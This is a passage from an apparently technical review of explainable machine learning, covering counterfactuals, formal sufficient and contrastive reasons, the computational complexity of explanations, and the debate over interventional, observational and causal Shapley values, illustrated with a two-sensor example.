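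Günther and colleagues turn this observation into a general theory. They start from all the functions that the model might be, given what the user knows, and keep those that make the correct prediction for x. An explanation narrows the set further, to the functions for which the explanation is also correct. They call an explanation informative if the narrower set is less complex, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels. If the user knows only that f is differentiable and that its outputs lie between −1 and 1, a gradient is not informative, because one can bend any function that makes the correct prediction for x in a tiny region around x until it has the required slope, without changing its values at the other inputs under consideration. Counterfactuals are not informative for differentiable functions either.

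Gradients and counterfactuals both become informative about changed inputs under stronger assumptions. For gradients, small slopes and curvature are enough. For counterfactuals, a limit on how fast the output can change is enough. Suppose the hospital guarantees that the predicted risk never changes by more than 0.01 per year of age. A 70-year-old patient with a predicted risk of 0.6 then knows that it would be between 0.5 and 0.7 if she were 60 and everything else were unchanged. Alternatively, a provider could attest that an explanation is valid for all inputs in some region around x.

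Günther and colleagues call current explanations of single predictions "meaningless" without such additions. This is too strong if the meaning of an explanation is the claim it makes. Their theorems concern what an explanation reveals about the rest of the function. Even if it reveals nothing there, a rejected applicant with a correct counterfactual still knows one application that the model would accept.

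Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues that no explanation simpler than its model can stay faithful under every distribution of inputs. The theorem behind this compares a full model with a simpler one built from an explanation. Suppose that their average errors on the usual data differ by at most ε₀, but that there is a group of cases for which the simpler model's average error is larger by at least δ. If cases from this group replace a share λ of the data, the simpler model's error exceeds that of the full model by at least

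λδ − ε₀

With ε₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, replacing a tenth of the data produces a gap of at least 0.04.

The theorem is narrower than the headline. It assumes that the troublesome group exists instead of deriving it from the explanation's simplicity. Its full model is a "ground-truth model" of the outcome, which may not be the model someone wants to explain. Li also uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the true relationships in the data. Still, a similar point holds for any explanation offered as a substitute for f, because the two will disagree on data concentrated on the inputs where they differ. A shift in the data cannot make a narrower claim false, such as one about a counterfactual or a slope.

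### Inputs that never occur

Explanation methods test how a model responds to changes by running it on artificial inputs. LIME may change a patient's age without changing the number of years she has smoked. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero starts from a patient with a blood pressure of 0. Such inputs are off-distribution, so the training data did little to determine the model's outputs for them. Two models that agree on every real patient can therefore get different explanations because their outputs differ on these artificial inputs.

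A common method for measuring a feature's importance to the whole model has the same problem. The method shuffles the feature's values among the test cases and measures how much the model's error grows. Shuffling breaks the connection between this feature and the others, so it may produce impossible cases, such as a six-year-old who has smoked for forty years.

The sensors show how misleading the result can be. Shuffling the second sensor's readings replaces X2 with a reading X2′ from another case. The model then returns X1 + X2′ instead of X1 + X2, so its error is X2′ − X2 and its mean squared error is 2. A model that always returned 0 would have a mean squared error of 1, and the best guess from the first sensor alone would have one of only ½. Shuffling makes the second sensor look so important because the model still adds the two readings as if they came from the same moment. In real pairs,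 the interference in the two readings cancels out, but after shuffling the model adds a second, unrelated interference. The two readings add up to 3 or more in about one case in 740 in the real data, and in about one in 24 after shuffling.

The increase of 2 correctly measures how much worse this particular model would do with mismatched readings. People who ask how important a sensor is often want to know how much accuracy they would lose without it. Finding that out requires a second model, built to use only the first sensor, and the loss is then ½.

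A dishonest provider can exploit an explanation method's use of made-up inputs. Suppose a bank's model discriminates by sex on realistic applications, but detects the odd combinations of features that the method produces and decides those by income alone. An explanation based mostly on such combinations will make income look decisive. It may correctly describe the model on the made-up inputs, but it doesn't describe how the model treats real applicants. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can be built to mislead explanation methods in this general way, and Günther and colleagues cite their work among several examples of manipulation.

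### When unusual inputs are the ones to ask about

Restricting explanations to inputs that resemble the data can hide a bias that users need to know about. Potyka and colleagues describe a credit model that has learned to give everyone from a certain ethnic group a low score. In the data, most members of the group also have low incomes, so a simple approximation that uses only income can match the model's outputs well and make it look unbiased. Sampling more closely from the data makes this worse, because the data contain few cases that would reveal the bias, such as members of the group with high incomes.

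The question in this example is what the model would do with a high-income applicant from the group. Her application would be unusual but possible, and running the model on it would give the answer. That answer is relevant even though the model had few such cases to learn from, because the bank will use the model's output if she applies. By contrast, no hospital will ever see a six-year-old who has smoked for forty years, but a hospital that wants to know how its model handles typing errors still has a reason to test that record.

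## Can an explanation be a guarantee that certain features settle the prediction?

An explanation can also name features that settle the prediction, meaning that no change to the other features would alter it. Suppose a bank's model rejects every applicant under 18. A 16-year-old's age then guarantees her rejection, whatever her income or savings. Unlike a counterfactual, this guarantee covers every applicant of the same age. Researchers call the study of such guarantees formal or logic-based explainability.

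### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Let S be a set of features and R the set of all the others. S is sufficient for the prediction f(x) if

f(x_S, z_R) = f(x) for every input z

The left side is the output for an input that has the values of x in S and the values of z in R. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives "abductive explanation" and "prime implicant explanation" as other names for a sufficient reason.

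A set S is contrastive if changing only the features in S can change the prediction:

f(z_S, x_R) ≠ f(x) for at least one input z

A contrastive reason is a contrastive set that contains no smaller contrastive set. It resembles a counterfactual, but it specifies only which features to change, not their new values.

The alarm from the sensor example sounds at (2, −1), where x1 + x2 is above 0. The first reading of 2 does not guarantee this, because the alarm would be silent at (2, −3). The second reading of −1 doesn't either, because the alarm would be silent at (0, −1). The only sufficient reason therefore contains both sensors. There are two contrastive reasons, one for each sensor, because changing either reading can silence the alarm.

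Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) explain in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that the two kinds of reason determine each other. If a set of features S shares no feature with some contrastive reason, the prediction can change while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. If S shares a feature with every contrastive reason, changing the features outside S cannot change the prediction, so S is sufficient. The sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive reason. Likewise, the contrastive reasons are the minimal sets that share a feature with every sufficient reason.

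One prediction can have several sufficient reasons. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) analyses a published decision tree for a medical diagnosis. For one patient, petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) alone settle the prediction. Her age also settles it when combined with neck stiffness, with the entry for vomiting, or with where she lives, seizures and headache together. This last combination would not settle the prediction without all four of its features. A doctor who sees only one of the four reasons could wrongly conclude that the other features were irrelevant to the result.

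### How solvers find a reason

Testing every input is impossible for most models, so researchers use automated reasoning programs. A SAT solver searches for values that make a logical formula true, an SMT solver also handles arithmetic, and a MILP solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The approach that Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, outline starts from a contradiction. In its simplest form, the search goes like this:

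1. Translate the model into formulas the solver can process.
2. Add a statement for each feature that fixes its value to the one in x, and a statement that the prediction differs from f(x). No input can satisfy all of these.
3. Remove the statement for one feature and let the solver search for an input that satisfies the rest. If there is none, leave the statement out. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other feature. The features whose statements remain form a sufficient reason.

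For the alarm, removing x1 = 2 lets the solver find (0, −1), so that statement has to stay, and the same happens with x2 = −1. One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The order of removal can affect the result. On the medical tree, the search ends with one of the reasons that include age if it starts by removing petechiae, but with petechiae alone if it tries to remove them last.

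### Every input, or every possible input?

Whether a guarantee holds "for every input" depends on which set of inputs it covers. If the second sensor cannot display anything below −1.9, a reading of 2 on the first sensor guarantees the alarm, and the sufficient reason shrinks to one sensor even though the model and the readings are the same.

The standard definition also considers every combination of feature values, including those that never occur. Suppose a hospital's model flags adults who have smoked for forty years. The sufficient reason for a flag contains both age and years of smoking, because the model would not flag a six-year-old with forty years of smoking. Among real patients, years of smoking alone is enough. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring such constraints on which values can occur together can greatly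 increase the number of redundant explanations, and proposes definitions that take them into account.

### Reasons that hold with high probability

A strict guarantee often needs so many features that it is hard to use. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) imagine an approved loan applicant whose guarantee involves the age of her account, her citizenship, income, debt ratio, credit history and employment. Applicants with the same income and debt ratio might have only a 2% chance of being refused. Most people would find an explanation with just those two features more helpful, as long as they were also told about the 2% chance.

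The probabilistic definition makes this trade-off explicit. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, S is δ-sufficient if

P( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

where z is a random input from a distribution D. The condition after the bar means that z agrees with x on the features in S. The choice of D can change the answer considerably, as the sensors show. The table gives the probability that the alarm sounds, first with the true joint distribution and then with each sensor keeping its own distribution but treated as independent of the other.

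| Known readings | True distribution | Sensors treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x1 = 2 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| x2 = −1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the first reading is a sufficient explanation if we treat the sensors as independent, but not under the true distribution. A first reading of 2 suggests that the interference was negative, which makes a sum below 0 more likely than it would be if the sensors were independent. The difference is even larger for the second reading. If the sensors were independent, a second reading of −1 would make the alarm unlikely, because the first reading would have to exceed 1 by chance. In reality, interference of −1 also raises the first reading by 1, so knowing the second reading doesn't change the probability of the alarm.

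A statement such as "this reading guarantees the alarm with 95% probability" is incomplete unless it names the distribution used to compute that probability. Treating the sensors as independent pairs readings from different moments, as shuffling does.

Anchors, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2018, are rules that approximate sufficient reasons. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes them as high-precision probabilistic explanations. An anchor's precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the input being explained. The algorithm estimates precision by running the model on samples. This doesn't require translating the model into logic, so it works even if only the model's outputs are accessible.

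However, a sample can miss exceptions. If a rule fails for 3% of inputs, there is still about a 5% chance that 100 random inputs will contain no failure, so Marques-Silva and Huang warn that an anchor may or may not be logically sound. The precision also depends on where the samples come from. With a threshold of 0.95, the first reading would be an acceptable anchor if the sensors were sampled independently, but not if real pairs of readings were sampled.

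### Which models allow an efficient search

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No such algorithm exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most experts think is false. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) brings together earlier results on explanations and adds new ones. In the table, an explanation is "minimal" if no feature can be left out, and "smallest" if no other explanation has fewer features.

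| Explanation | Decision trees | Neural networks and tree ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient reason for one prediction | Polynomial | Hard in general |
| Smallest sufficient reason for one prediction | NP-hard | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-hard) |
| Smallest contrastive reason for one prediction | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Minimal δ-sufficient reason for one prediction | NP-hard, even with independent features | NP-hard, even with a fixed dataset as D |
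| Minimal δ-sufficient reason for the whole model | Polynomial with independent features | Polynomial with a fixed dataset as D |

Finding a single sufficient reason is also tractable for several other model families, including linear classifiers and monotonic ones, whose output never reverses direction as a feature rises. For a linear model, checking a set of features only requires setting every other feature to its least favourable value and adding up the contributions. The hardness results concern the worst case, so a solver may still be quick on a particular network.

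The last row of the table is the most surprising. To explain a whole model, Bassan and colleagues average, over all inputs x, the probability that the prediction stays the same. They show that this makes the search easier because knowing another feature never lowers the average, although it can lower the probability for a single input.

For example, a model might answer yes when two switches are in the same position. Each switch is on with probability 0.3, independently of the other, and in the case to be explained both are on. The probability of yes is 0.58 with neither position known, 0.3 with one switch known to be on, and 1 with both known. A search with a threshold of 0.5 that starts from both switches and removes one at a time would stop immediately, because removing either lowers the probability to 0.3. It would miss the empty set, which also meets the threshold. Averaged over all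 inputs, the probability that the prediction stays the same is 0.51, 0.58 and 1 for zero, one and two known switches. These averages rise with each known switch, so a search that used them could not miss a smaller set in this way.

Finding a sufficient or contrastive reason amounts to finding a small set S of features whose value v(S) is at least δ, where v is the probability of keeping the prediction for a sufficient reason and of changing it for a contrastive one. For whole models with independent features, a simple algorithm that adds one feature at a time finds an explanation whose size is within a known factor of the smallest. For single predictions by neural networks or tree ensembles, Bassan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any such factor unless P = NP.

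These results help a developer who wants to know which features a model doesn't need. With δ = 1, the sufficient reason for the whole model is exactly the set of features the model uses. The results are less useful to a rejected applicant, because the average probability can be high even when the probability in her case is low.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang use sufficient reasons to criticise SHAP, the most popular form of feature attribution. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. SHAP is based on Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the features could become known.

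An example from Létoffé and colleagues has two features, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the model returns 1. If the first is 0, the model returns 3/2 when the second is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. For the input (1, 1), the first feature guarantees the output and the second is irrelevant. With all four inputs equally likely, the expected output is 3/4 if neither feature is known, 1 if the first is known, and 5/4 if only the second is known. Learning the first feature before the second raises the expected output by 1/4, and learning it after the second lowers it by 1/4. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0. Learning the second feature raises the expected output by 1/2 if the first is unknown and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so its Shapley value is 1/4.

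In an example from Marques-Silva and Huang, a decision tree has four features and returns 1 only if the first is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), it returns 0. The values of the other three features guarantee this output, and the first feature is irrelevant. Yet the first has a Shapley value of 0.17, while each of the others has −0.12.

To see how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in absolute value for at least one of the 16 inputs. Counted per input, the rate is about 10%. In the medical tree, the problem affected 151 of 768 inputs (19.7%), but the 768 include every combination of values the tree allows, and some may never occur in a patient.

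One reply, which *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* already discusses, is that the two measure different things. The four-feature tree supports this reply. Learning that the first feature is 0 raises the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, because the output would always be 0 if that feature were 1. The positive score correctly reflects this rise, even though the feature plays no part in guaranteeing the output of 0. But the measures are somewhat related. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* cites a result that each term in a Shapley value measures how much a feature adds to the sufficiency of a particular set of other features.

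Marques-Silva and Huang's best argument is about what users have been told, such as the claim they quote from Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This claim is false for the first feature of the tree if it is read as a statement about one prediction. The underlying axiom covers only features that never change the expected output, whatever else is known, and this feature does change it. The examples therefore refute a common reading of Shapley values, but they do not show that the values are wrong about expected outputs.

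*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem solely to using expected outputs. Létoffé and colleagues replace them with a quantity that is 1 if a set of features is sufficient and 0 otherwise, and apply the same Shapley formula. In the two-feature example, the corrected scores are 1 and 0. For the alarm at (2, −1), each sensor's score is ½.

They compared the rankings from SHAP with those from a tool for computing the corrected scores, which checked sufficiency only on sampled inputs. They report "essentially no correlation", but their figures vary widely. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. Low overlap is expected if the two scores measure different things.

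The corrected scores agree with relevance by construction, but they ignore the size of the effects. Replacing −1/2 with −1,000 in the two-feature model would leave the scores unchanged, because they depend only on whether the output differs from 1. They may be enough for someone who wants to know why an alarm sounded, but a doctor looking at a predicted risk usually also needs to know how much each feature changes it.

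## Do Shapley values describe the model or the data?

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, come from cooperative game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members, which requires knowing what every smaller team would have earned. When the rule is used to explain a prediction, the features are the members and the prediction is the earnings. But a model has no output for an input with missing features, so anyone who applies the rule must first decide what to count as the output when only some features are known, and the meaning of the resulting values depends on that decision.

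### The formula and its axioms

Let N be the set of all n features, and let the value function v(S) give the output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every subset S that does not contain i. The bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Two features have only two orders, so the formula becomes

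φ₁ = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features get the same score if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets a score of 0.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two other value functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

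This resembles an argument by derivation, which Bordt and colleagues accept as a way of giving a statistic an interpretation. But the axioms concern only the value function v, not the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that researchers have used many value functions with very different results, and conclude that this makes the uniqueness proof meaningless for explanations. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) presents the null player axiom as a guarantee that a feature "completely disconnected from the model's output" gets a score of zero, but whether the axiom guarantees this depends on v.

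Linearity is also hard to justify on its own. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the other axioms. Without linearity, other rules would also satisfy the remaining axioms, such as dividing the total equally among all features that are not null players.

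### Two ways to fill in missing features

Most of the dispute concerns two value functions. Let R be the features outside S, and let X be a random case from the data distribution. The interventional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

and the observational one is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose we know only that a patient is 70. The interventional version takes the records of random patients, changes the age in each to 70, and averages the model's outputs. The observational version averages the outputs for patients who are 70. If the features are independent, both give the same result. Many papers call the interventional version "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the observational version "conditional" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of inputs where real data lie.

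Users of SHAP may not know which version they are computing. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with the observational value function. Their KernelSHAP algorithm assumes that features are independent to make the calculation feasible, so it computes the interventional version instead. The status of TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for tree-based models, was even less clear. Kumar and colleagues classified it as observational, but in an experiment in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020), its scores were closer to the interventional ones. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that TreeSHAP assumed the distribution "generated by the tree", a third option. The developers later changed the software.

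### What the sensors get

For the two sensors, f(x) = x1 + x2, and both readings average 0. If only the first reading is known, the interventional version replaces the second with its average, so v = x1. Similarly, v = x2 if only the second is known. The observational version instead sets v to the best guess of the signal from the known reading, which is x1/2 for the first and 0 for the second.

| Known readings | Interventional, (2, −1) | Observational, (2, −1) | Interventional, (0, 1) | Observational, (0, 1) |
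|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

At (2, −1), the observational version gives the second sensor 0 because its reading never changes the expected output, which stays at 0 if that reading is learned before the first sensor's and at 1 if it is learned after. At (0, 1), each sensor gets ½ because, in either order, the reading learned first leaves the expected output at 0 and the other raises it to 1.

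So the zero for the second sensor at (2, −1) was an accident of that input. In general, the observational scores are

φ₁ = ¾x1 + ½x2 and φ₂ = ¼x1 + ½x2

and φ₂ is zero only if the signal and the interference are equal in size and opposite in sign. For any other pair of readings, the second sensor gets a non-zero score, even though it is a suppressor variable, which has no relation to the signal and helps only by cancelling noise in the other reading.

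The interventional scores also include a misleading zero. At (0, 1), the first sensor gets 0 because its reading is average, even though the model uses both sensors equally.

Interventional and observational Shapley values make different claims. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, the interventional score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). This is how much the output would fall if the feature were set to its average and the others stayed the same, which can be checked by running the model. The observational score is how much someone who knows the data distribution would revise their expectation of the output on learning the feature's value, averaged over all orders in which they could learn the features. Checking this requires the distribution as well as the model.

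### The case for intervening

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is correct and that SHAP's original definition was a mistake. They give the example of a model that returns the first of its two features. In the data, the two features are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the interventional scores are (½, 0), but the observational scores are (¼, ¼) because knowing the second feature's value also tells you the first's.

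Janzing and colleagues make a causal argument that distinguishes the features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. A patient's age and blood pressure are related in the world, but anyone can type a different age into the model without changing the blood pressure entry. The entries cause the output, so the explanation should describe their effects. If we set some entries by hand and leave the rest alone, the remaining entries keep their usual distribution. This gives exactly the interventional value function, whatever the causal relations between the real features. They therefore warn against attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the observational version more accurately.

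Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion by restating one of the axioms. Under their Dummy axiom, feature i must get a score of 0 if changing it alone never changes the output of f. This resembles the null player axiom, but it applies to the model instead of the value function. Interventional values satisfy the Dummy axiom, but observational values satisfy only the null player axiom, because a feature the model doesn't use can still change the expected output. In a test on records of 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used only three of the ten available features, but the observational version also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such a score that the model uses a forbidden feature.

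Someone who prefers observational values can reject this axiom. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a weaker version, which requires a score of 0 only if neither the model nor the density of the data depends on the feature.

### The case for staying on the data

Frye and colleagues object that interventional scores depend on off-distribution inputs, so two models that agree on all real cases can have different interventional scores. Such models must have the same observational scores.

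Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with a neural network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the entry for sex changes. The new model made the same predictions as the original for over 98.5% of the people in the data. Its overall interventional score for sex fell to zero, but its observational scores remained similar to those of the original. They conclude that interventional scores can hide a model's dependence on sex, since other features can stand in for it.

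The interventional score of zero is still correct for the new model, since changing the entry for sex has almost no effect on its output. But the score can't show whether the model treats men and women differently through related features. The observational score responds to relations between sex and other features, including harmless ones, so it doesn't establish unfair treatment either.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues generated cases with 20 features that are all noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that are outliers, the first five features instead reflect the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features got the five highest scores. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the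 highest. The observational explanations were wrong much less often. The interventional version combines features from different cases, which breaks the agreement between the readings, so it compares an outlier largely with other, artificial outliers.

This result shows that the interventional version measures something strange here, but the standard of correctness comes from how the data were generated. Janzing and colleagues made the opposite choice in their experiments. They used linear models and counted the interventional score, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), as each feature's true contribution. Each standard therefore favours one version from the start.

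Frye and colleagues also derive a result that makes observational scores easier to interpret. If f returns the true probability of an outcome y for every input, then v(S) is p(y | x_S), the probability of the outcome given only the known features. The scores then describe how informative the features are about the outcome. To check this, they predicted LSD use from whether people had used each of ten other drugs. They trained 1,024 models, one for each subset of the ten features, and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the observational scores of a single model. If a model is inaccurate, however, its observational scores describe how informative the features are about its predictions rather than about the outcome.

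### A choice between two problems

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and observational scores a "catch-22", because the former depend on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs and the latter depend on which features one includes.

A small model shows the second problem. Suppose A and B are independent switches, each on half of the time, and the model returns 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. When both are on, A and B each get a score of 0.375. If we add a feature C that always equals B, the observational scores become 0.417 for A and 0.167 each for B and C. The model's predictions are the same, but A now looks much more important than B. If B is a sensitive feature and C an innocent-looking copy of it, two audits of the same model could give different results depending on whether they include C.

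Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that observational values violate linearity rests on the same effect. In their example, two models with one feature each sum to a model with two features. If all three models formally take both features, the expected outputs of the first two sum to those of the third, and so do the scores.

Other problems remain even if the features are independent and the two versions agree. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with a single feature,

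f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

where the feature has a standard normal distribution and the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and therefore a Shapley value of 2. She might take this large positive score as a reason to increase x, but 2 is already the highest possible output. Products cause a different problem. If a model multiplies three independent features with an average of 0, the input (10, 1, 0.1) has an output of 1, and each feature gets ⅓ regardless of its size. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values may suggest questions about a model but do not directly answer those that users ask, such as whether accuracy would improve without a certain feature.

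### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that having two versions is not a flaw, because each is meaningful for a different purpose. They call interventional values "true to the model" because these suit someone who wants to know how a particular model makes its predictions. Observational values, which they call "true to the data", suit a scientist who uses the model only as a tool for studying the process that produced the data.

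Chen and colleagues' first experiment used data on 25,535 participants in an American health survey. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input, so its interventional score was zero. When they included BMI in the observational calculation, it received credit because it is correlated with features the model uses, and the other features became relatively less important. They suggest that the observational calculation could reveal a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, but note that an ordinary correlation analysis can do the same.

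In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on LendingClub loans to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one.

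But this result was almost guaranteed, because the log-odds in logistic regression are a linear function of the features. Setting a feature to its average changes them by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), so the interventional ranking puts the features in the best possible order for this test. The experiment confirms that these scores are true to the model, but not that they are good advice. An applicant may be unable to change a feature such as her age, and the average may not be a sensible target for the others.

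For the third experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing these genes' activity and adding random noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. Both versions of the Shapley values ranked the 40 genes better than chance, but the observational ranking included more of them at each cutoff in the list. Lasso can drop a gene that influences the response and keep a correlated gene instead, and the observational version still gives the dropped gene some credit.

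However, the same mechanism also credits genes that have no influence but are correlated with one of the 40, so a high score is only a reason to test a gene. Changing the model also worked. Chen and colleagues fitted an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated features, and its interventional scores did about as well as the Lasso's observational scores. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

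Choosing a version by purpose resolves the conflict over BMI, since its score of zero and its positive score answer different questions. It doesn't help with the person with x = 1 in Kumar and colleagues' example, because both versions give the same score there.

### Intervening in the world

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third version. Like Janzing and colleagues, they ask what would happen if we set the known features to their values, but they mean an intervention in the world instead of a change to the entries in a form. Their value function is

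v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

where "do" indicates that someone sets the features instead of observing them. Changing a real feature can change others. For example, the season affects the temperature, so it can affect predicted bicycle rentals even if the model uses only the temperature. Heskes and colleagues divide each score into a direct effect, through the model's use of the feature, and an indirect effect, through other features.

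In the bicycle example, the season gets credit even though the model ignores it. If another model predicted hotel occupancy from the season alone, the temperature would get no credit, because changing the temperature would not change the season. The observational version would give credit to the ignored feature in both cases, and the interventional version would give it credit in neither.

Heskes and colleagues applied their method to a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13°C on both days. The interventional explanations were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. The causal explanations differed because 13°C is cool for October but warm for December.

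The causal version requires knowledge that the data alone cannot provide. In the sensor example, the same model and data give different causal scores at (2, −1) depending on what the second feature is. If it is only a measurement of the interference, tampering with the second sensor would not affect the first, and the causal scores are (2, −1), the same as the interventional ones. If it is the interference itself, setting it to −1 also raises the first reading by 1 on average, so the expected output stays at 0 and the causal scores are (1.5, −0.5).

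Users often don't know the full causal structure. Heskes and colleagues' method requires only a partial causal order and a judgement about whether related features at the same level influence each other or have a common cause. *Asymmetric Shapley values* uses causal knowledge differently, by averaging only over feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. This gives more credit to the earliest cause but violates the symmetry axiom.

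### Estimating what usually goes together

The observational version is also hard to estimate, because it requires the distribution of the missing features for every subset of known ones, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. The obvious estimate is the average output for recorded cases that match the known values exactly. If the patient whose prediction is being explained shares no value, such as blood pressure or BMI, with any other patient, she is the only match as soon as one feature is known. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi observed that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this.

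Accepting close matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be. Cohort Shapley also averages over similar recorded cases. Other methods assume that the data are normally distributed, or train a generative model to fill in missing features.

Frye and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, training a second model to predict the output of f from inputs with some features hidden. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average output given the visible features, which is the observational v(S). On the drug data, where the lowest possible error was 0.0436, this method had an error of 0.0441, compared with 0.0536 for a generative model and 0.0634 for the interventional calculation. However, the drug data have only ten yes-or-no features, so exact matches are common. On their larger datasets, they could compare the methods only with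 each other, not with the lowest possible error.

### The question in 2026

Researchers are still working on this estimation problem. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models that can make predictions for new tables of data. It describes the observational version as standard and leaves the interventional one aside, which reflects a convention but does not answer Janzing and colleagues' objection.

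Marques-Silva and his colleagues object to using expected outputs at all, so better estimates would not satisfy them. In Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature example, the features are independent, so both versions give the irrelevant feature the same score of ¼.

Some methods use Shapley values as inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an audit that trains a classifier to predict a person's protected group from the Shapley values of the model's decisions about them. If the classifier does better than chance, the auditor concludes that the model treats the groups differently, even if both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate.

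The choice of value function can decide the result of such an audit. Suppose a hiring model uses only a test score, which has the same distribution in both groups. The data also include the applicants' school grades, and one group's schools grade more generously. Because the model ignores the grades, their interventional Shapley values are always zero, and the audit finds no difference between the groups. Their observational Shapley values can be nonzero because grades are correlated with test scores. Together, the observational values for grades and test scores can reveal which applicants have high grades for their test results, and therefore which group they probably belong to. The audit would then report unequal treatment even though the model uses only the test score.

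## Can explaining a model tell us about the outcome it predicts?

The second sensor's reading is independent of the signal Y, yet the model that recovers Y perfectly gives that reading as much weight as the first sensor's. Anyone who takes a large weight as evidence that a feature is related to the outcome will be wrong about this sensor. People often make this inference. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) reports that scientists use explanations of models to infer which features predict crop yields, personality traits and seasonal rainfall, although nobody designed the methods for this purpose.

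### Suppressor variables

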